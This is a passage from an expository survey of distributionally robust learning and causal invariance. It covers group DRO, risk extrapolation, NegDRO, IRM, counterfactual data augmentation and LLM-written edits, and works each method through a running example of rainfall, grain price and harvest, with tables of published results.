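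G-causal transport needs the whole graph, and omitting a real arrow is worse than adding an unnecessary one. An unnecessary arrow permits more transport plans, so the ball grows without losing any distribution it already contained, though the predictor may become too cautious. With an arrow from every variable to every later one, G-causal transport becomes adapted transport. But if the price responds directly to rainfall and the graph omits that arrow, no model with that graph can produce the true distribution, so the true distribution lies outside the ball at every radius. When a user is unsure whether an arrow exists but confident of its direction, it is therefore safer to include it.

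When the causal direction is in doubt, one can evaluate the model under each plausible graph and report the highest worst-case loss. In the example, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.58 if any policy is possible. The union of the two graphs' ambiguity sets is also an ambiguity set, so this is still an ordinary DRO evaluation.

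## Can the ambiguity set be built from training environments?

A user who trusts no causal graph can still build an ambiguity set from data collected in several environments, because a relation that differed between districts or years in the past may well differ again. The simplest such set contains the training environments and their mixtures. Larger sets extend the differences between environments beyond those in the data, and using them sometimes leads to the causal predictor.

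### Mixtures of the environments

*Group DRO* minimizes the largest risk in any environment. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines group DRO's ambiguity set as all mixtures of the environments, which it calls groups. The weights in a mixture are nonnegative and sum to one, so the set is the *convex hull* of the environments. Since mixing never raises the worst-case risk, the worst case over this set is the largest risk in any one environment. The set is also small, with at most four dimensions for five environments, however many variables the data contain.

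Suppose the three-variable example has two environments of equal size. In a calm market the noise N2 in the grain price has variance 1, and in a volatile market it has variance 3. The risks of a linear predictor are

calm:  (1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + b2²

volatile:  (1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + 3·b2²

Least squares on the pooled data gives (0.67, 0.33). No predictor has a lower risk in the volatile market than in the calm one, so group DRO is equivalent to least squares on the volatile market alone, which gives (0.75, 0.25). Group DRO keeps some weight on the price because the price is informative in every mixture. If the price instead responded to the harvest in opposite directions in the two environments, an equal mixture would leave the price uncorrelated with the harvest, and group DRO would return the causal predictor (1, 0).

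*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee can extend beyond mixtures. Suppose rainfall has the same distribution in two training districts, but an extra unit of rain adds 1 unit to the harvest in the first and 3 units in the second. A third district where it adds 2 units everywhere is not a mixture of these, because a mixture would contain farms of both kinds and so have more variable harvests. The largest risk over the two training districts still bounds the risk in the third. The same holds whenever a district's regression function is a weighted average of the training ones, with no negative weights. For squared error, this result requires the features to have the same distribution and the noise to have the same variance in every district.

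If the noise variances differ, the noisiest environment can dominate the worst case. One can then subtract a baseline from each environment's risk. Regret subtracts the risk of the best predictor for that environment, and the *negative reward* subtracts the risk of always predicting zero. Minimizing the largest negative reward gives the *maximin effects* of Meinshausen and Bühlmann. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in the first district and 9 in the second, and rainfall has mean 0 and variance 1. The three criteria then give three different slopes:

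| Quantity whose largest value is minimized | Slope |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 3 |
| Regret | 2 |
| Negative reward (maximin effect) | 1 |

Minimizing worst-case squared error gives the noisier district's slope, minimizing worst-case regret gives a slope halfway between the two, and the maximin effect includes only the part of the slope that both districts share. If the slopes had opposite signs, the maximin effect would be zero.

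Freni and colleagues use random forests, which average many decision trees, to minimize the largest risk across training environments. Their main method grows the trees as usual, then recomputes the predictions at the ends of the branches. In a simulation with three environments, the method's error was 2.25, compared with 6.97 for an ordinary forest. A neural network trained by group DRO, which has the same objective, had an error of 11.88, so the choice of model can matter as much as the ambiguity set.

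A neural network that fits every training record has almost no loss in any group, so it is nearly optimal for both ordinary training and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a set of photographs in which hair colour is the target and gender the spurious feature. Both methods correctly classified only 41.1% of test images in the worst group. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3%, while ordinary training fell to 25.0%. The groups were combinations of hair colour and gender, so the researchers had to know the spurious feature in advance.

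### Negative weights

The convex hull ends at the most extreme training environment. *Minimax risk extrapolation* (MM-REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), goes further by allowing negative weights. The weights still add to one, but each may be as low as −γ. This is an extrapolated set, and its worst-case risk has a simple form. The environment with the largest risk gets all the weight it can and every other environment gets −γ, so

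worst-case risk  =  largest risk + γ · Σ (largest risk − R_e)

where R_e is the risk in environment e and the sum runs over all environments. At γ = 0 this is group DRO. As γ grows, unequal risks become more and more expensive, and the solution may accept a higher risk in the easiest environment to bring the risks closer together.

In the example, the volatile market gets weight 1 + γ and the calm one −γ. The coefficient on b2² becomes 3·(1 + γ) − γ = 3 + 2γ, so the solution is

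b2 = 1/(4 + 2γ),  b1 = 1 − b2

This is the least-squares predictor for a market in which N2 has variance 3 + 2γ.

| Method | (b1, b2) | Risk in the calm market | Risk in the volatile market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Group DRO (γ = 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Extrapolation, γ = 1 | (0.83, 0.17) | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Extrapolation, γ = 10 | (0.96, 0.04) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
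| Limit for large γ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Both training risks rise with each row from group DRO onwards, so a user who judged these predictors by their performance in the training environments would never choose the last one.

The same work also proposes V-REx, which adds β times the variance of the risks to their sum. Its weight on the price, b2, solves β·b2³ + 3·b2 = 1 and falls to about 0.09 at β = 1000. V-REx is easier to train because its penalty is smooth, but it no longer takes the worst case over a fixed set of weights on the risks.

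### When equal risks identify the causes

For linear models, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that a predictor with equal risks must use the causal coefficients if the environments include three different hard interventions on every feature. If a feature's coefficient is wrong, the risk after setting that feature to x is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points, so the risks can't be equal under all three interventions. Two interventions are not enough because, in the example, setting the price to 2 and to −2 gives every linear predictor the same risk in both environments.

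Three interventions per feature are a lot to ask for. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, study the same minimax problem under the name *NegDRO* and need far fewer environments. In their linear model, environment e adds a random disturbance δ_e to the assignments of the features and leaves the assignment of Y alone. Hidden common causes are allowed as long as they do not change. Let D_e = E[δ_e·δ_eᵀ] be the matrix of the disturbance's mean squares and products, and β the vector of causal coefficients. The risk of any predictor b is then

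R_e(b) = (a part common to all environments) + (b − β)ᵀ·Gᵀ·D_e·G·(b − β)

where G is an invertible matrix that depends on the causal model. At b = β the second part vanishes, so the causal predictor has the same risk everywhere.

The environments must differ enough for β to be the only predictor with equal risks across them. The identification condition is that there are two separate groups of environments such that a weighted average of the D_e in the first group is larger in every direction than a weighted average in the second. Suppose the condition holds and some other b also had equal risks. Averaging its risks with the same weights would give the same value for both groups, but the condition implies that the first average is larger, which is a contradiction.

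Two environments can therefore be enough for any number of features, if one has stronger disturbances than the other in every direction. In the example, it would be enough for one environment to have both more volatile weather and a more volatile grain market. Using fewer environments doesn't reduce the disturbances needed, because every feature must still vary more in one environment than in the other.

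If only the price is disturbed, the condition fails. The risks are equal for every predictor that ignores the price, including the constant zero. Among these predictors, (1, 0) has the smallest risk, so minimizing the risk subject to equal risks still finds the causal predictor. Wang and colleagues prove that this works in general when there is no hidden confounding, the environments disturb all the direct effects of Y, and those disturbances are uncorrelated with the disturbances to other features.

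The method can also fail with two quite different environments. Suppose N1 has variance 3 in the first environment, N2 has variance 3 in the second, and all other variances are 1. Each environment has the stronger disturbance in one direction, so neither dominates. For every γ above 0.5, the worst-case problem has two solutions, (1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2), each with a risk of 0.8 in both environments. The causal predictor also has the same risk in both environments, but that risk is higher, so no choice of γ makes it a solution. Adding a third environment without disturbances would fix the problem, because the average of the first two dominates the third.

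### Negative probabilities and lost convexity

A combination with negative weights may not be a probability distribution. When the noises are normal, the density of N2 at zero is 1.73 times as high in the calm market as in the volatile one. If the volatile market has weight 1 + γ and the calm market has weight −γ, the combined density at zero becomes negative once γ exceeds 1.37. This doesn't matter for linear predictors under squared error, because their risks depend only on means, variances and covariances, and the combination shares these with a valid distribution in which N2 has variance 3 + 2γ.

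Wherever the combined density is negative, larger errors *lower* the weighted sum of the losses. A more flexible predictor can therefore reduce the objective by making mistakes on records typical of the easier environment, until the risks are equal. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that the method can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere when some examples are noisier than others.

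A single γ also extends every direction in proportion to how much it varied in training, so the features that varied most reach impossible values first. The same work gives an example with four environments and two yes-or-no features. The first feature is present in 40% or 60% of cases, and the second in 10% or 90%. At γ = 0.5, one corner of the extrapolated set has the first feature in 80% of cases, which is reasonable, but the second in 170%.

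Subtracting a convex risk can also make the objective non-convex, with several local minima. For example, when the environments disturb N1 and N2 separately, the point halfway between the two solutions, (0.8, 0.2), has a higher worst-case risk than either solution. In other problems of this kind, a descent method could stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in their model when the identification condition holds. Any point where the objective is flat lies close to the causal coefficients, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. Their algorithm repeats two steps: it finds the worst weights for the current coefficients, and then takes a gradient step on the risk with those weights. With n records per environment and T steps, the remaining error is of the order of

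1/γ + T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/4)

Because of the last term, halving the sampling error takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for most regression estimates. When the environments disturb only some features, the proven rate drops to n^(−1/8). Whether a fast algorithm can do better is an open question.

NegDRO avoids searching through all subsets of the features. In simulations with 5,000 records in each of four environments, two methods that do search through subsets reached the 30-minute limit at 20 and 25 features, while NegDRO handled 120. But one of those two methods was more accurate than NegDRO with 20 features or fewer. The simulated data satisfied the assumption that the noise in Y never changes, so these results are little evidence of how NegDRO performs when that noise changes.

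NegDRO also did better than DRIG, the earlier method that needs one calm environment as a reference, in a simulation where the second environment disturbed only the direct effect of Y. As γ grew, NegDRO's estimates approached the causal coefficients, while DRIG's moved away from them even with 10,000 records per environment. This is probably because sampling error can make the second environment look calmer than the reference in some direction. DRIG then rewards large coefficients in that direction, whereas NegDRO penalizes differences in risk whichever environment has the higher risk.

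### What if the noise in the target varies?

Now let N2 have variance 1 in both environments and let the noise in the harvest, N_Y, have variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Perhaps plant disease makes harvests more erratic in one district. The risk in the second environment is

(1 − b1 − b2)² + 3·(1 − b2)² + b2²

and extrapolation gives

b1 = 1/(4 + 2γ),  b2 = 1 − b1

This example mirrors the first, so every row of the table still holds, with the same risks, if we swap the two coefficients. Group DRO gives (0.25, 0.75), and as γ grows the solution approaches (0, 1), which predicts the harvest from the price alone. That predictor's error is −N2, which has the same variance in both environments, so its risk is 1 in each. The causal predictor has risks of 1 and 3, so equalizing the risks selects the spurious feature instead of the cause.

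Replacing risk with regret does not make the causal predictor the solution, because its regrets, 0.5 and 2.25, are also unequal. If N_Y and N2 both have variance 3 in the second environment, the solution is (0.5, 0.5) at every γ.

An extrapolated set magnifies whatever varied in training, as does a set built from anchors, which act as continuous environments. Here the extrapolated set contains districts with even more erratic harvests, where the price is the better predictor. The solution (0, 1) is therefore correct for this set, but it would be a mistake to interpret it causally or to expect it to hold if a decree set the price.

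One might hope to detect this from the data, but without further assumptions that is impossible. Let X2 now be the amount of fertilizer and H the poverty of the soil, which nobody recorded:

X1 := N1

X2 := X1 + M + H

Y := X2 − H

Farmers use more fertilizer on poor soil, and poor soil lowers the harvest. H has variance 1, and M has variance 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. Substituting gives Y = X1 + M and X2 = Y + H, the example's equations with M in place of N_Y and H in place of N2, so the two models produce the same data in both environments. But in the fertilizer model, only the mechanism of X2 changes, and the correct causal coefficients are (0, 1).

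Suppose an intervention sets X2 to 4 in the first environment. In the price model, predicting Y from X1 alone has a risk of 1, and predicting it from X2 alone has a risk of 18. In the fertilizer model, these risks are reversed. No method that uses only data from the training environments can give the right answer in both models. To choose between the models, Wang and colleagues assume that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment, which rules out the price model.

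### Invariant risk minimization and hidden causes

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for a representation of the features, such as a subset of them, for which the same linear predictor is best in every environment. Among these representations, it selects the one with the smallest total risk. In practice, a penalty on the gradient of the loss replaces the exact requirement.

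In both two-environment examples, the best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 alone is 1 in every environment. When the noise in Y varies, the best coefficient for X2 alone changes from 0.67 to 0.8, and the best pair of coefficients changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). IRM therefore selects (1, 0), even though that predictor's risk triples between environments. IRM requires the best prediction to stay the same but lets the size of the errors vary, while risk extrapolation (REx) compares the sizes of the errors. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* confirms in tests on simulated linear models that REx performs poorly and IRM performs well when the noise in Y varies.

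For the fertilizer model, (1, 0) is the wrong answer. Because of the hidden common cause, the causal coefficients do not give the best predictions in any environment. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) uses a different invariance for this case. The gradient of the loss at the causal coefficients is not zero, but it is equal across environments if only the noise of the features changes.

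The earlier model with X := H + N_X and Y := X + 2·H + N_Y shows the difference. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for a coefficient b is the average of the error times X, which is

(1 − b)·(1 + v) + 2

when N_X has variance v. Only b = 1, the causal effect, makes this the same for every v, and the common value is 2. Requiring a gradient of zero gives b = 2 at v = 1 and b = 1.5 at v = 3, so no single coefficient satisfies the requirement in both environments.

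Their method, derivative invariant risk minimization, minimizes the average loss plus a multiple of the variance of the gradients between environments. Bellot and van der Schaar relate it to the same extrapolated set, with weights no lower than a negative limit. They prove that the worst-case risk over this set is at most the sum of the average loss, a term that grows with the differences between the gradients, and a term for differences in the mean square of Y. This is an upper bound, so minimizing it need not give the minimax predictor. In a simulated example with a hidden common cause and true coefficients (0, 1), the estimates were:

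| Method | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0.91, −1.02) |
| IRM | (0.75, −0.76) |
| REx | (0.14, 0.62) |
| Equal gradients | (0.01, 0.95) |

Equal gradients do not protect against a change in the noise of Y. In the price model with variances 1 and 3, equal gradients lead to (0, 1), as equal risks do. Bellot and van der Schaar do not consider this a defect, because they also want robustness to changes in the target and in hidden variables, if the training environments contain such changes.

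IRM is limited under covariate shift because the full set of features already satisfies its invariance requirement, so the requirement does not help choose between accurate predictors. A model that is too simple for the data may still perform badly where records are rare. Methods that compare risks across environments give these records more weight, because the environments where they are common have larger risks.

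### Colored MNIST and later tests

The coloured MNIST digits mentioned earlier are a good case for extrapolation. Arjovsky and colleagues' version, Colored MNIST, puts the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. A digit's colour matches its label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that ignores colour can be at most 75% accurate.

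Colour is more predictive than shape in both training environments, and therefore in every mixture of them. The test environment, however, is the combination with weight 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second, since 8·80% − 7·90% = 10%. An extrapolated set with γ = 7 therefore contains it, and in this case no probability is negative.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reported these accuracies in 2020:

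| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The differences between the three invariance methods are small, and some of the results came from settings tuned on the test set. This tuning is a serious reason for doubt, because a user who faces an unknown shift has no test data to tune on.

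The researchers also made versions of the task in which the mix of classes, digits or shades differed between the training environments. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all of them. To check whether poorly chosen settings explained this, they tried 340 random combinations. When the training environments overlapped little, IRM never did better than guessing. V-REx did better than guessing in only 2% to 24% of the trials, so its success depended heavily on finding the right settings.

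DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, can compare methods using settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, without access to the test environment. Under this procedure, accuracy on its version of Colored MNIST was 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the invariance methods no longer have an advantage. On three sets of natural images, the accuracies of the three methods differed by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

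How the settings were chosen probably explains much of this. Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, so choosing settings on held-out data from them leads to weak penalties that let the model keep using colour. A large γ makes sense only if we already believe that the test environment lies far outside the training ones, which the training data can't confirm.

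## Does counterfactual data augmentation achieve the same robustness?

Extrapolation can only extend differences that the training environments already contain. If the price of grain has never moved independently of the harvest, a user can still write records in which it does. *Counterfactual data augmentation* copies a training example, changes a spurious attribute, keeps the label, and trains on the originals and the copies together. For example, the copy of one year's record might have the same rainfall and harvest but a price drawn at random. (The causal normalizing flows described earlier also produce artificial records, but they sample them from a fitted model instead of editing real ones.)

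### The average over edits and the worst case

Ordinary training on the pooled original and edited records minimizes a weighted average of the risks over a set of interventions. The user sets the weights by choosing how many edited copies to make and which new values to give them. DRO instead minimizes the largest of these risks.

In the three-variable example, suppose that a share q of the records are original. In the rest, an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 3 replaces X2. The variance of X2 stays at 3, but its covariance with X1 falls from 1 to q, and its covariance with Y falls from 2 to 2q. The least-squares equations are

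b1 + q·b2 = 1

q·b1 + 3·b2 = 2q

and their solution is

b2 = q/(3 − q²),  b1 = 1 − q·b2

With one edited copy per original, q is 0.5 and the solution is (0.91, 0.18). The weight on the price reaches zero only if we throw away all the originals.

Group DRO finds the causal predictor, (1, 0), from the same records, whereas minimizing the average risk does not. No predictor has a risk below 1 on the edited copies, and (1, 0) is the only linear predictor that achieves 1. Its risk on the originals is also 1, so it has the smallest worst-case risk over the two groups.

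| Training method | (b1, b2) | Risk in training | Risk with X2 shuffled | Risk with X2 set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.25 |
| Pooled, one copy per original | (0.91, 0.18) | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| Pooled, nine copies per original | (1.00, 0.03) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Pair penalty, κ = 1 | (0.88, 0.13) | 0.78 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| Group DRO on originals and copies | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

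Pooling removes most of the damage here, which may be enough in practice, but the result depends on the values the editor picks. If the editor sets the price to 0, its training mean, in every copy, one copy per original gives (0.8, 0.4), with a risk of 3.6 when a decree sets the price to 4.

### Penalizing differences within a pair

The *pair penalty* in the table uses the fact that each copy belongs to a particular original. It adds to the training loss κ times the squared difference between the two predictions. In the example, that difference is b2 times the change in price, and the change has a mean square of 6. The objective is therefore

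(1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + b2² + 6κ·b2²

and its solution is

b2 = 1/(2 + 6κ),  b1 = 1 − b2

This is the same objective as in anchor regression with an anchor that shifts the price, so it equals the largest risk over all independent price shifts with a mean square of at most 6κ. Raising κ enlarges the ambiguity set. For nonlinear predictors, a large κ penalizes any dependence on the price so heavily that only functions of rainfall remain. Of these, the causal predictor has the lowest training risk, and it is minimax by the theorem of Visentin and Cheridito.

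The pair penalty can work even when pooling achieves nothing. Suppose the editor keeps the harvest fixed and redraws only the noise N2, so that the new price still follows the harvest. The copies then have the same joint distribution as the originals, and pooling gives (0.5, 0.5) no matter how many copies are added. But the squared difference between the two prices in a pair averages 2, so the pair penalty gives b2 = 1/(2 + 2κ), which still goes to zero as κ grows.

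Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen observed this in photographs. They trained a network on 20,000 images to detect glasses, after lowering the quality of the images with glasses. In the test set, the images without glasses had the lower quality. The ordinary network misclassified 2% of images like those in training and 65% of the test images. They then copied 5,000 of the images with glasses at slightly different qualities, drawn from the same low range. Adding the copies to the training data barely changed the result, because low quality still went with glasses. Penalizing differences within each pair of original and copy reduced the test error to 13%. Applying the penalty to pairs of different photographs of the same person, which also differ in many other ways, reduced it only to 28%.

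They also prove a result for logistic regression when the spurious "style" features affect the image linearly. If style can shift without limit, the pooled predictor has an infinite worst-case loss, while the worst-case loss of a predictor trained with an infinite pair penalty approaches the smallest possible value as the data grow. The difference between two images of the same object is a direction in which style can move the image. Once there are as many independent differences as style features, a predictor that gives equal outputs within every pair has an output that can't depend on style. The editor therefore needs to produce enough independent directions of change, but the changes don't have to be extreme. In their approximation for small shifts, the weight on the standard-deviation penalty is roughly the size of the largest expected shift.

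### Which invariance to require

Editing is difficult when the attribute affects a whole document. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask what one can do without edited copies. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

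f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))  for all z and z′

Ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′), but we can use them to check an independence condition that any counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy. The condition depends on the causal direction.

Suppose the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and let Z be the review's sentiment. Books may attract both kinder reviews and more generous voters, so the type of product can be a common cause of sentiment and votes. The part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect is then independent of sentiment, so the right condition for an invariant prediction is that f(X) is independent of Z. Requiring independence *given the label* would be wrong, because the votes depend on both the text and the common cause. If a dull review got many helpful votes, its voters were probably generous, which makes positive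 sentiment more likely too.

Suppose the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a rating. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, then genre and rating are associated, and any text that expresses the rating is associated with genre too. Requiring f(X) to be independent of genre would remove useful information about the rating. f(X) should instead be independent of genre given the rating. The same condition applies when the text causes the label and the association comes from how the sample was selected, provided the association is purely spurious.

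Veitch and colleagues tested penalties for both conditions on Amazon reviews. One task was to predict from a review's text whether the product was clothing. Here the product causes the text, and the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than no penalty did. On a set of sentence pairs whose labels caused the text, the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, while the other penalty did not improve it.

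They also ask whether the best invariant predictor is minimax. Their ambiguity set keeps the causal graph and the label distribution fixed and lets the spurious association between Y and Z vary. The best invariant predictor is minimax if the association is purely spurious, every value of Z occurs with more than one label, and some further conditions hold, but not in general. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, which readers then find more helpful. An invariant predictor must ignore length because sentiment affects it, even though length helps predict helpfulness in every distribution in the set.

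When the label causes the text, this minimax predictor differs from the causal predictor, which would be a constant, as in the test-ordering example. An invariant predictor may use any effect of the label that Z does not affect. Counterfactual data augmentation also allows this, because it removes only the edited attributes and leaves other features that don't cause the label.

### Text edited by people

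In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit the part of a film review that determines its label, reversing the label with as few changes as possible. Words such as "romantic", which were associated with positive reviews in the original data, usually stayed in place, so they appeared under both labels.

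In the three-variable example, counterfactual augmentation is like copying each record, reversing the signs of X1 and Y, and leaving X2 unchanged. In the pooled data, X2 then has zero covariance with both, so least squares gives exactly (1, 0) with only one copy per original. But the editor must know the correct label for the new features. People can tell whether an edited review has become negative, but nobody can fill in the harvest for an imaginary dry year without already knowing how rain affects it.

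The researchers collected revisions of about 2,400 reviews, at $0.65 each. They compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on an equal mixture of originals and revisions. The models were a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier based on word frequencies, and BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of text.

| Training data | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
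|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Originals and revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The large gains on revised reviews come partly from familiarity, because crowd workers doing the same task wrote the revisions in both the training and test data. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77% of the time, so a flexible model could in principle learn a separate rule for each. Results on other sources are better evidence of robustness. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter messages and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five models and these three sources, training on the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

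Results were less favourable for natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs helped no more than adding a similar number of unedited ones, and that it could make models less robust on difficult examples.

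### Incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021) explain these mixed results with a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If an edit reverses the label and changes every stable feature, a model trained on the original and edited examples together gives the spurious features zero weight. If the edit changes only some stable features, the others stay the same under both labels, so the model learns to ignore them along with the spurious features. When the edited features carry too little of the stable signal, the model performs worse than it would without augmentation.

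For example, one can turn an implied sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model that sees many such edits may rely on verbs and overlook a change from "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He tested this by training on one type of edit at a time, with 700 originals and 700 revisions, and compared it with 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns give the accuracy on test pairs for each type of edit:

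| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped on test pairs of that type and hurt on the other three. Replacing whole phrases, a broader type of edit, worked better on some unfamiliar edits. Mixing more types without enlarging the training set improved accuracy on MNLI, a dataset with more varied sources. But even with all the types, the revised data worked better than unedited data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, the revised data lowered accuracy on MNLI from 73.8% to 70.0%.

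The edits can also create spurious features. Contradictions already contained words such as "not" more often than other pairs, and the revisions strengthened this pattern. On test pairs designed to break it, accuracy fell from 57.5% with unedited data to 49.6% with revised data.

Edits that keep the label fail in the opposite way, because the model continues to rely on whatever they leave unchanged. In the example where the bread price follows the grain price, if the copies change only the grain price, a strong pair penalty leads to (0.67, 0, 0.33), which puts the weight on the bread price instead. The Wasserstein ball gave the same solution when only the grain price could move, and a price decree harms it just as much.

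Changing a true cause while keeping the label does more direct damage. If independent draws replace *rainfall* in half of the pooled records, least squares gives (0.18, 0.64), so the augmentation strengthens the dependence on the price. Editing X2 would be the same kind of mistake in the cause model, where X2 is the amount of fertilizer. Choosing what to edit therefore requires the same causal knowledge as setting transport costs.

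### Anchor Data Augmentation

One can try to avoid this decision by generating the changes automatically. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, adapt anchor regression. They replace the anchors with clusters of similar records and move every record, features and target together, along the line through the centre of its cluster:

new record = centre + (old record − centre)/√γ

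The method draws a new γ between 1/α and α for each training batch. A γ above 1 moves a record towards the centre, and a γ below 1 moves it away. Because the target moves with the features, small movements approximately preserve even a nonlinear relation between the two.

For a linear predictor with fixed clusters, we can work out what this random choice does. Let R be the prediction error and R_A its average within the cluster. The expected loss on the new records is

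E[R_A²] + E[1/γ]·E[(R − R_A)²]

which is the objective of anchor regression, up to a constant factor, with the single value 1/E[1/γ]. If γ is uniform between 1/4 and 4, that value is only 1.35, and between 1/10 and 10 it is 2.15. Averaging over strong and weak shifts thus gives protection against fairly weak ones. The clusters also aren't valid anchors in general, because a record's cluster depends on its features, including the spurious ones. The minimax theorem for anchor regression therefore doesn't apply.

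The experiments are better read as tests of general accuracy than of causal robustness. On SkillCraft, a dataset of video-game players whose training and test data come from different skill levels, the average error fell from 6.15 with ordinary training to 5.30, and the error at the worst skill level fell from 7.91 to 6.88. On an airfoil-noise dataset with no shift between training and test data, the error fell from 2.76 to 2.36. Gains elsewhere were mostly small, and on a set of altered clothing images the error rose from 0.164 to 0.175. Schneider and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of the closest competing method, C-Mixup, whose reported average error on SkillCraft was slightly lower than theirs.

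### Edits written by language models

Language models make it practical to produce edits that target many attributes, but adding more edits does not always improve robustness. *CREST* (2023) trained a sentiment classifier with machine-written edits that reversed the label. Adding edits equal to 4% of the original dataset improved accuracy on every outside dataset and worked better than human edits. At 85%, accuracy on these datasets began to fall.

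Later methods choose the edits more deliberately. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to a label, then uses a language model to rewrite premises so that the same phrases appear with a different label, and several other models to check the results. *CoBA* (2025) no longer limits edits to minimal changes that reverse the label, and tries to counter several biases at once, including gender bias.

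*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, on both edits to causes and edits that should make no difference. A language model first improves or worsens an answer in one respect that matters, such as accuracy, and tries to keep everything else constant. But a more accurate answer may also be longer, which would train the reward model to give longer answers higher scores. The method therefore also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model has to learn to ignore the remaining differences between them.

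*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) makes the edits after training, by changing the shortcut in each test example. When the shortcut is a person's gender, another model evaluates each rewrite, and automatic checks confirm, among other things, that the gender words agree and that the length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. The editor can also mark an edit as infeasible rather than force a change that would alter the meaning. Test-time augmentation usually averages the predictions over the edited versions. In the three-variable example, averaging the least-squares predictor over random prices leaves 0.5·X1, with a risk of 1.25. This predictor is stable when the price changes, but its risk is higher than the causal predictor's risk of 1 because the weight on rainfall still comes from training with the price.

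All these methods need a list of attributes to edit. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose the list from unlabelled training texts. Each proposed attribute comes with a short program that checks whether a text has it, and counterfactual edits then test whether the classifier relies on it. This can find attributes that the user overlooked, but only if the language model proposes them and a program can detect them.

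## How is the size of the set chosen, and do causal sets do better on real data?

The radius of an f-divergence or Wasserstein ball usually reflects how far a sample may lie from the distribution that produced it, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In anchor regression, γ instead limits the strength of future disturbances, which doesn't depend on the amount of data.

### Radii from confidence arguments

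The standard argument takes the smallest ball that contains the true training distribution with a chosen probability, say 95%. For data with only a few possible values, classical statistics supplies the radius. Suppose we record only whether each harvest was good or bad. In large samples, 2n times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the sample approximately follows a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 3.84. The radius is therefore

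r = 3.84 / (2n)

or 0.019 for 100 records and 0.0002 for 10,000.

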